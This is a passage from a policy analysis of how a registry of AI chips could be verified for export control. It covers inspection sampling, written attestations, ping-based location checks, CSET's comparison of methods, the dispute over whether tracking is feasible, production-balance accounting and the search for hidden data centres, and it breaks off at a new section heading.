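A registry is accurate if every chip in it is at the location listed in its entry. An official can check this by visiting the building, asking the owner for a signed statement, or timing a signal from the chip. These checks differ greatly in cost and in how hard they are for a dishonest owner to defeat.

### Physical inspection

Avellar describes how BIS or an approved auditor could inspect a data centre. Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of its racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors choose chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the list, and take photographs stamped with the time and place. Avellar treats serial numbers as a first screen and suggests confirming them by switching on a chip and checking its cryptographic signature.

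One reason to ask for names in advance is that in the Super Micro case, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the building's local law firm during the inspection.

Inspectors also need a list to check against, and BIS's current records are a poor one. Export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, not what is in a building today. A few data centres with a special authorisation must already keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, and a registry would extend a similar requirement to everyone else. Without a list, an inspector can notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly holds, but not that 100 chips out of 10,000 are missing.

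### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a site has N registered chips, d of them are missing, and an inspector checks n chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is

1 − C(N−d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n chips out of N, and C(N−d, n) is the number of those choices in which every chip is present. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the inspector sees nothing wrong.

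For a site with 10,000 registered chips, a 95% chance of noticing a loss takes:

| Chips missing | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 29 |
| 100 | about 294 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling works well for finding large thefts but is impractical for finding small ones. If the same share of chips is missing, the size of the site barely changes the number of checks needed. An inspector needs about 298 checks when 1,000 chips are missing from a site of 100,000, only four more than when 100 are missing from a site of 10,000.

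The formula assumes that the inspector picks each chip separately, which is tedious because 294 random chips would be spread over about 265 servers. Opening 37 servers and checking all eight chips in each is quicker and covers 296 chips. This method works just as well if a thief has taken one chip from each of 96 servers. But if the thief has taken 12 whole servers and left dummies in their place, the inspector has only about a 30% chance of opening a dummy, although the same number of chips is missing. An inspector with limited time should check one chip in each of many servers.

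The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises a missing chip every time. If good fakes pass half the checks, the number of inspections needed rises from 294 to about 590. If the inspector only reads stickers and the owner has moved the missing chips' stickers to dummies, no sample is large enough to detect the loss.

### Why announced visits are weaker

An announced visit shows that the owner could produce the chips on a particular day. With a week's notice, an owner who has lent 100 chips to an unauthorised site can bring them back for the inspection and send them out again afterwards. A hundred chips fit in 13 servers, which one lorry can carry. The chips would pass every identity test because they are the registered chips.

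Announcing which chips the inspector wants to see is even worse. If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 294 will contain about three of them on average. An owner who receives the list in advance has to recover only those three. If the inspector draws the sample after arriving, the owner has to recover all 100 to be safe.

Surprise visits are hard abroad, since American officials can't walk into a Malaysian data centre without permission. Inspectors can keep much of the benefit, with no extra permission, by not revealing which chips they will check until they are in the building. If an owner has several sites, inspecting them all on the same day stops it from moving one set of chips between them.

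An inspection result holds only for the day of the visit, however well the inspector chooses the sample. A chip can be moved the next morning, and if visits are yearly, nobody will look for it for another year.

### Inspecting from a distance

Video is a cheaper way to inspect chips. Fixed cameras can watch the racks, or staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them. The main danger is that the company substitutes AI-generated footage. Avellar suggests giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code the auditor has just supplied, and using cameras that sign their footage. These measures make the video harder to fake, but they don't stop a company from putting a convincing dummy chip in front of the camera.

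The inspector could instead ask the owner to send in the chips. In Avellar's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random from a registry, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check the chips and return them. Meeting the short deadline is supposed to show that the chips were already in the country.

Return requests could disrupt data centres more than Avellar expects. Avellar argues that data centres replace failed chips anyway, and cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, and a single sample of 294 would require removing more than six times that number. If BIS asked for only 45 chips, it would have about a 36% chance of noticing that 100 were missing. A smuggler who still had access to a chip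 could also meet the deadline by flying it back and posting it locally, since a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours. Return requests seem more useful for checking a few suspicious chips than for auditing a whole site.

### Written attestation

A written attestation is a company's signed statement that its chips are accounted for. The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would accept attestations in place of inspections or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Attestations cost almost nothing and can cover chips that are switched off, in transit or disconnected from the internet.

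An attestation gives officials no independent evidence of where a chip is. Its value comes from the penalty for lying. Suppose a company sells 100 chips at $50,000 each and signs a statement that it still has them. It takes in $5 million. If inspectors visit one site in twenty each year, and a visit has a 95% chance of exposing the loss, the chance of being caught that year is

0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%

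The penalty would have to be more than about $105 million for the average loss to exceed the proceeds. A large American company might face such a penalty and be able to pay it, but a small broker abroad could not pay it, and its owner might never enter an American court.

Honest companies can also sign false statements. If the Super Micro allegations are true, a compliance officer who saw the dummy servers could have signed in good faith. The form should therefore require the company to state what it found, how it checked, and who did the checking.

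Auditors can compare a statement with the paperwork. Avellar describes tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts, but rates this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated corporate structures. The method would mostly catch unsophisticated offenders.

Attestations are more useful when combined with inspections. If a company swears on 1 June that 10,000 listed chips are in a building, and an inspector can't find five of them on 3 June, the company will struggle to claim that those five failed in March. The attestation has to list individual chips for this to work. If it said only that "all" chips were accounted for, the company could decide afterwards which ones it meant.

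### How a timing signal works

Ping-based or delay-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, carries out the check:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the registry's record of that chip.
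4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.
5. The registrar compares this distance with the chip's registered location.

The signed reply is ordinary device attestation, and the landmark server adds the clock. If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d can be no more than

d = v × t ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, and nothing travels faster. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark:

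300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so the limit falls to 1,000 km. This limit is realistic for most internet connections, but a determined smuggler could use radio links for part of the route, where signals travel faster than they do through glass. The 1,500 km limit holds whatever equipment the smuggler uses.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables take detours, equipment along the route adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which proposed a similar check for websites, cites measurements in which the edge of the network alone added about 5 milliseconds. With that delay, a chip at the end of 500 km of fibre would take 10 milliseconds to respond, which would show only that the chip was within 1,000 or 1,500 km of the landmark server.

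Whether that is good enough depends on how far the landmark server is from China. Sanya, in the country's far south, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds rules out Sanya, and rules out Shanghai and Beijing by a wide margin. Ruling out China is harder from Thailand because the Chinese border is only about 830 km from Bangkok. A landmark server in Bangkok would need a reply within about 5.5 milliseconds, assuming the signal could travel at the speed of light. If the edge of the network takes 5 milliseconds, only about half a millisecond is left for the cable and the signature.

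Using several landmark servers can narrow the area. Each server's reply time limits how far away the chip can be, which gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes methods that estimate the most likely position from all the delays together. These estimates are more precise but easier to manipulate, because they treat a slow reply as a sign that the chip is far away, and an owner can slow any reply. A registrar that expects cheating should rely on the circles, because no owner can make a signal travel faster than light.

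### What a timely reply proves

A timely reply proves that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance of the landmark server at that moment. It doesn't show who owns the chip, or whether a developer in Beijing is renting it.

The proof also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn that a smuggler who extracted it could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China. Avellar adds that someone who took control of a landmark server could report false times, and that private fibre lines could make a distant chip look closer than it would over the ordinary internet. Private lines can mislead a registrar that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one that uses the limit set by the speed of light.

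A late reply proves very little, because the chip may be in China or the network may be busy. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest result removes most of the delay caused by congestion, which varies between tests, and leaves the delay caused by distance.

A missing response is the hardest result to interpret. The chip may be in a crate, in a repair shop, in a building without power, or in a military data centre that stays off the internet for security. A smuggler may also have disconnected it from the network and be using it in Shenzhen. Because these cases look the same remotely, somebody has to investigate. The CAIS Action Fund points to periodic on-site audits as the bill's option for sites that stay offline.

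When a chip stops responding, investigators can learn more from that if they have a registry. If the chip responded from Johor every week until 14 May and then stopped, they know roughly when a truck may have taken it away. They can also see whether 500 other chips in the same building stopped responding that week, which would be hard to explain as ordinary failures.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive method in which systems installed together keep checking that their neighbours are still there. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid an alarm, though the checks don't show where the group is. The method might suit operators of offline sites who worry about losing a few chips, but it would not help much against smugglers who divert thousands of servers before installation.

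### What CSET found

The most thorough comparison of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is correct, a cheat can't easily fake it, and officials can run the check repeatedly.

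As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Avellar rated several of the same methods for effectiveness and was kinder to one of them:

| Method | How it works | CSET | Avellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the chips | Meets all four criteria | High |
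| Ping-based check | A landmark server times the chip's reply | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chosen chips to an inspector | Falls short on security | High |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches through a camera | Falls short on security | Medium |
| Inventory management tool | Software lists the operator's chips | Falls short on security | Not rated |
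| GPS | The chip's position comes from satellite signals | Falls short on security | Not rated |
| Network topology | Software infers the place from the networks the chip connects to | Falls short on security | Not rated |

CSET's lower opinion of mail-in inspections seems right, given how far a parcel can travel in 48 hours. CSET also rejects GPS, which is far more precise than a ping, though that precision is useless if the owner can feed the receiver a false signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that worked out the ping-based method, likewise accepts a much vaguer location in return for one that is difficult to fake.

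CSET did not include written attestation among the methods it reviewed. A signed statement without supporting evidence would presumably fail on verifiability, because an outsider has nothing to check it against.

To compare the two methods that passed, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. The ranking is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on one disputed figure for the price of a visit or the amount of smuggling. But it does depend on the range of costs and tactics that CSET chose to simulate, and smugglers may think of other tactics.

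Each inspection needs people, travel and time on site, while a landmark server can test one more chip at almost no extra cost. Avellar, using IAPS's figures, puts the firmware at under $1 million and the network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the upper figure, the servers would cost $12.50 per chip per year if they covered a million chips. That excludes the investigators who would have to follow up failed checks, who could easily cost more than the servers.

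CSET is more cautious about the total, which it calls a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Pings would produce leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. CSET says the method's shortcomings are significant enough to limit its net value and have received too little attention. It advises Congress on how to require location checks if Congress decides to, but does not recommend requiring them.

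In that case, CSET would have companies begin with any method that meets the four criteria, so that they could test different versions. After the trial period, BIS could require the best one or continue to allow a choice. CSET expects the best system to be a central network of landmark servers, with a few inspections to investigate leads. Its separate cost-benefit analysis also supports this combination. Avellar proposes a similar arrangement but would add a video check between the ping and the visit. That seems reasonable when a few chips at a site have stopped responding, but if a thousand have, the extra step would mostly give the owner time to prepare for the visit.

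If companies can at first choose how they are checked, dishonest ones will choose the method that is easiest to fool, while honest ones will choose the cheapest to run. For example, if BIS allows yearly inspections as an alternative to weekly pings, smugglers' customers will ask for inspections. CSET's criteria only partly control this risk.

### The dispute over feasibility

American politicians and chip companies have argued since 2025 about whether the technology to track chips exists. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told Reuters that year that it "already exists". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

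Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's position in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Foster wants the bill to pass and his is only one side's memory of a private conversation, so his account shouldn't carry much weight on its own.

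Nvidia's public record supports Foster better. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Researchers had already built a simple version on H100s. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Avellar reports that the company was also developing a location check based on communication delays with Nvidia's servers, which would appear first on its Blackwell chips.

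On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. It said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also continue to check customers' sites after shipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that this was a change from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to face Congress about chips reaching China.

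The idea is hard to call infeasible now that the largest member of the main group opposing it has made a version compulsory for some customers. But the industry's objection that it is "untested" still has some merit. A working prototype shows that the physics and the software are sound, and its use on a hundred thousand chips shows that ordinary customers can install the software, but neither shows how well the system would hold up against a customer who tries to deceive it. In 2025, Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether its tool could prevent smuggling.

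Fleet Intelligence also began as a convenience for customers. It is free and open-source, and Nvidia promoted it in May 2026 as a way for customers to see all their GPUs, monitor their health and check their integrity (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). An operator with nothing to hide has good reason to run it properly, but a smuggler would leave it off or run it only on the chips still in the right place. The new requirement will therefore work only if Nvidia keeps its own list of the chips each neocloud bought and follows up on any that never report.

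Some customers will comply without much pressure. Martin quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, who called the new rules "another hurdle" but would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less confident about what the tool can do alone, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that no single company could stop smuggling and that government was needed too (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

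Sources also disagree about how soon location verification could be ready. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. Avellar thinks the method could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated it highly feasible but expected it to take two to four years. The trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any requirement begins. The CAIS Action Fund objects that this is circular, since nobody will deploy it globally until somebody requires it. CSET's trial period is a sensible solution, because it would produce the missing evidence while the requirement was already in force.

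Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that tracking isn't feasible, because chips sit deep inside servers and layers of other companies' infrastructure. It adds that turning their locations into useful intelligence would take a vast system and reliable international cooperation. The layers are less of a problem than this suggests, because a landmark server needs only a connection to the chip, whatever lies in between. Cooperation is a bigger problem, because if a chip in Thailand stops responding, someone there has to let an inspector in.

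### Whether location checks make chips less secure

A chip needs software to answer messages from outside, and an attacker may find a flaw in that software. Millions of chips would run the same firmware, so one flaw could affect all of them. The results would also be sensitive, because a current map of the world's AI chips would be useful to spies and, in a war, to people choosing targets.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that chips already send out a lot of data about their temperature and power use, so adding location would be a minor technical change. This is only a partial answer, because operators usually collect that data themselves, inside their own networks, and may be much less willing to let a chip respond to a server run by someone else.

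Careful design deals with more of the problem. The chip only has to sign a random number, so its reply need not contain anything about the customer's model or data. Avellar would limit the location software's access to the rest of the chip, which should make a flaw in that software less useful to an attacker. Publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, lets outsiders look for flaws. Customers with especially secret work could stay offline and accept inspections instead. The map of chip locations is harder to protect, because it would be just as tempting to a spy whether the locations came from pings or inspectors' reports.

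Much of the anxiety is about a kill switch, a way to turn chips off remotely. A chip that only answers location requests does not need one. But Foster has said that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The security objection is much stronger against that plan, because honest data centres might be unable to bring their chips online if the licensing system broke down or an attacker got into it. If the landmark servers broke down, officials would have no locations for a few days, but the chips would keep running.

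## Chips that were never registered

An inspector who finds every registered chip in its place has shown that the registry is accurate, but not that it is complete. An unregistered chip has no entry to check, no listed owner to sign a statement and no key on file for a landmark server to test.

### Why the entries are not enough

Suppose one country has a million covered chips and registers 900,000 of them, while another has 900,000 and registers them all. Inspectors who sample from the two lists will get identical results, however large the samples are. To tell the countries apart, they need evidence from outside the registries of how many chips each country should have.

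The share of unregistered chips can be estimated from the chips that customs officers, police and repair workshops happen to handle. If they handle 1,000 covered chips in a year and 20 have no registry entry, the estimate is 2%. The true share is probably higher, because people who hide chips keep them away from customs officers and official repairers. A count that starts at the factories avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on hidden chips being found.

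### The chip balance

Nuclear inspectors use this kind of count. They take a plant's opening stock, add the material that came in, and subtract the material that went out and the stock at the end. Whatever remains is "material unaccounted for". Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, draw on the nuclear system and propose monitoring key materials alongside a global registry of computing supply. For chips, the balance would be:

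chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips registered − chips proved destroyed

"Chips registered" must count only open entries, because otherwise the registrar would subtract destroyed chips twice. If factories have made 1,000,000 chips, the registry has 960,000 open entries and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of 25,000 chips, then 15,000 are unaccounted for. Those chips could all be in one secret data centre, or the gap could be due to a lost file.

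| Number | Where it would come from | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | Wafers started, dies per wafer and yield, checked against memory deliveries and packaging output | A false yield, or a factory that nobody counted |
| Chips registered | Open entries in the registry | Duplicate entries, or entries for dummies |
| Chips proved destroyed | Inspectors' records and makers' receipts | False write-offs |

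The errors in the last two rows make the remainder too small. For example, if an owner registers 1,000 dummies, they cancel out 1,000 missing chips. The registrar should calculate the remainder separately for each model, because otherwise 1,000 surplus entries for old A100s could offset 1,000 missing H100s.

### How a false yield hides chips

The number of chips produced is the hardest to establish. TSMC could tell a registrar how many wafers it had started for each design, but some dies on every wafer fail. The yield is the share that work:

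working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's, so 20,000 wafers carry about 1.2 million. If 80% of them work, the factory has 960,000 good dies. If it reports a yield of 75%, the registrar will expect only 900,000, and the factory can pass off the rest as rejects:

1,200,000 × (0.80 − 0.75) = 60,000

Once the maker registers the other 900,000 chips, the balance is zero. Each percentage point of yield in this example equals 12,000 chips.

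Outsiders can't easily tell whether a factory is reporting its yield honestly, because yields tend to start low on a new design and improve with practice. Chip designers also sell dies with small faults after switching off the faulty parts, so which dies count as good is partly a commercial decision. The most direct check is to make the factory keep its rejects, so that inspectors can count them and test a sample.

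Memory deliveries provide a second estimate. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the memory makers have delivered 5.76 million stacks, enough for 960,000 chips. A company that reports only 900,000 chips must account for the other 360,000 stacks. It could blame packaging failures, which can ruin the memory along with the die, but it should then have 60,000 ruined packages to show an inspector.

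Packaging output provides a third estimate, probably the best one, because inspectors can count finished packages. The wafer and memory figures would still help detect dies packaged elsewhere.

Researchers already make rough versions of these estimates. Epoch AI has estimated how many logic and packaging wafers and how much memory the leading designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, according to its *FAQ* on chip components. It measures memory in dollars, so anyone who wants the number of stacks has to assume a price. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how it checks its chip sales figures by comparing the results with analysts' estimates of supply. A registrar could do the same with suppliers' delivery records, if governments gave it the power to demand them.

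Smugglers can disguise memory, too. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* summarises research by SemiAnalysis on banned Samsung memory that reached China attached to a cheap logic die. The solder was weak so that buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. A registrar relying on packaging records would have listed the memory as part of a harmless product.

### The balance in public data

No registry exists, so nobody can calculate the real balance. The nearest public substitute is in *How to Catch a GPU*, in which Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company:

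20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

About 1.12 million of the remainder belong to Chinese companies that Epoch AI does not list individually. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this too, which would leave about a million untraced.

These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

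The number of physical chips could be quite different from the number of H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's suppliers shipped about 800,000 of its TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, has about 15% of an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s, which is nearly 1.5 million chips. H100-equivalents are useful for judging how much computing power is missing, but the balance has to count physical chips because a registry would need an entry for each one.

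The number of chips "traced to an owner" is an estimate. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI divides estimated sales among companies using their financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It has no list of serial numbers behind the totals and does not apply strict legal criteria for ownership. It records most chips as sold when the designer delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a chip could count towards a cloud company's total before the company had received it.

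The total is an estimate based mostly on revenue and prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals whose upper end is typically about twice the lower end. It covers five designers, starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, and does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's Trainium chips. In its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, it starts from two data centres that together hold an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2s, and guesses that these are about half of all those in use. There would be 3.25 million Trainium2s in use if the true share were 40%, and fewer than 2.2 million if it were 60%.

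Even a 5% error in the world total would be about a million H100-equivalents, as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. Public data therefore can't show whether a million H100-equivalents are hidden or never existed.

The method works better on a single company. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves at least 50,000 unaccounted for. Some may have been in storage or in transit, but the gap is far too large to be due to rounding, and investigators can ask specifically where those chips are.

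Mismatched trade statistics can also be a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them from customs than the exporter does. The figures can also differ for innocent reasons, for example when goods travel through Hong Kong and each country records the journey differently.

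### How many chips a nearly complete registry would miss

A registry that covered 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents would still miss about 200,000, enough for two training runs on 100,000 H100s each. If one organisation held most of the missing chips, it could use them to run a secret AI programme.

The figure is also growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at the same rate since December 2025, when Epoch AI's ownership data ended, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and 1% of that is 400,000.

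Researchers know the locations of far fewer chips than they can assign to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share at identified sites at 15%, but this figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database gives 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the remaining chips are probably not hidden, because the database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, lacks many data centres below 100 megawatts.

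### Chips sold before the registry began

No AI chip in use today was registered when it left the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests registering existing chips by having owners declare them and inspectors visit. Cameras or the chips' own signals would then track them.

A registrar could record most of the existing stock fairly easily from five companies' inventories. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The remaining 29% would be about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, spread across cloud companies, universities, governments and unidentified owners.

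Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to add to a registry. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 466,000 chips, with about 3% of the world's AI computing power, had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. If a registry had been running when Nvidia sold them, most would have had an entry, and investigators could have seen who was supposed to have them. A registry that starts now would have no record of them, and their holders won't declare them if that amounts to a confession. It therefore seems sensible to offer an amnesty to owners who come forward in the first few months. This might persuade a Malaysian broker with leftover stock, but a Chinese company would still have little reason to report to an American agency.

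The unregistered old stock should shrink quickly as a share of the total. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip is registered, the share made up of older chips after *t* years is at most:

1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ

The old chips' share comes to 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. But their number falls only as they wear out. That number matters more than the share if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability.

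### Chips made outside the registry's reach

The United States can require Nvidia to report its output to a registry, and can put pressure on TSMC, but it can't require a Chinese factory to report chips made for Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speeds.

WireScreen cites an assessment by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Huawei's total AI computing power would be about 2% of Nvidia's over 2025 to 2027. That is still a large number of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger would have nearly 80,000.

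Chips outside a registry need not be secret. Researchers found the Horinger site, for example, and estimated its capacity. A registrar could put such estimates in a separate column of the balance. They would have wide margins of error, but leaving them out would be worse. If the registrar omitted Huawei from both the chips produced and the chips registered, the balance could come to exactly zero while every Ascend chip in China was missing from it. Chips from small designers that Epoch AI does not track could be missed in the same way.

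This gap will probably grow because China is building its own supply chain, and American export controls give it a reason to build faster. Closing the gap would require an agreement that includes China.

Secret factories are a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can build a hidden factory for leading AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. If weaker chips became good enough for dangerous work, a hidden factory would be easier to build, but it would still be larger and easier to find than a data centre that used its chips.

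### New chips that disappear before their first entry

Chips can also leave the supply chain before anyone registers them. If registration had begun at packaging, it would have missed the dies that TSMC made for Huawei's front companies. WireScreen cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more over those dies. The threat of such a fine gives a manufacturer a reason to investigate its customers before shipping the dies.

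The later chips are first registered, the more of them can disappear without a record. Epoch AI cites a report that about 700,000 H200s were unsold at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.3 million already shipped. If companies had to register chips only at the first sale, about a third of all H200s would have been in warehouses with no official record, and some could have been stolen without making any registry entry false. Registration at the packaging plant would have covered them. Recording the number of good dies leaving the fabrication plant might also have let officials notice the dies that went to Huawei.

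The number of chips lost in this way grows with production unless officials reduce the rate of loss. If factories make 10 million chips and half a percent go missing, 50,000 are lost. If output grows 2.5-fold the next year and the rate stays the same, 125,000 are lost. But a registrar has more control over this source of missing chips than over any other, because it involves only a few factories and packaging plants. Koopmanschap and Barten would even halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. That is plausible under a strict treaty, but hard to imagine as a way of enforcing American export rules.

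### Finding hidden data centres

The balance gives the number of missing chips but not their location. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore examine how small a data centre can be before searchers stop being able to find it. If every new chip is registered, the search is needed only once, when the agreement begins. Their answer depends mainly on cooling equipment, which is visible from above:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | What it could be confused with |
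|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial site |

One paper concludes that searchers can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but far fewer sites below that size. Electricity records are also more useful for finding large sites. The paper cites an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

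Other methods don't reliably find chips missing from a registry. Monitoring the internet reveals little because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Informants can report a site of any size, but a small one employs fewer people who might talk.

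An owner can make unregistered chips harder to find by generating electricity on site, which keeps the owner out of the utility's records, or by putting the chips underground. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might then escape notice, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The threshold of 10,000 is tentative. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single public analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of these. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that they have not studied concealment in depth, and they leave open how the United States and China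 would check each other's enforcement.

Epoch AI's data suggest that the threshold may be too optimistic. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. It could therefore exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents without the cooling equipment that searchers look for. Epoch AI has learned to recognise these buildings by comparing them with others that Amazon owns, but this wouldn't help with an owner who had built only one. Epoch AI expects the design to become rarer as chips use more power in less space.

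Cooling equipment reveals how much power a site uses, but not how much computing it does. Colossus 2 has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a 10-megawatt site, which is at the limit of detection, would have nearly 12,000 with the same equipment. If the next chips do twice as much work for the same power, a site of that size will have more than 23,000.

An accurate tally of chips produced against chips accounted for would reduce the dependence on satellites, because a hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing. If a million are missing, nobody can rule out a secret site with 100,000. If better factory records cut the number missing, including the margin of error, to 5,000, a site with 100,000 would be impossible, even if no one had searched for it. This reasoning requires honest production figures, and a state that hides chips from a treaty body may control the factories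 that report those figures.

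## What United States law would record

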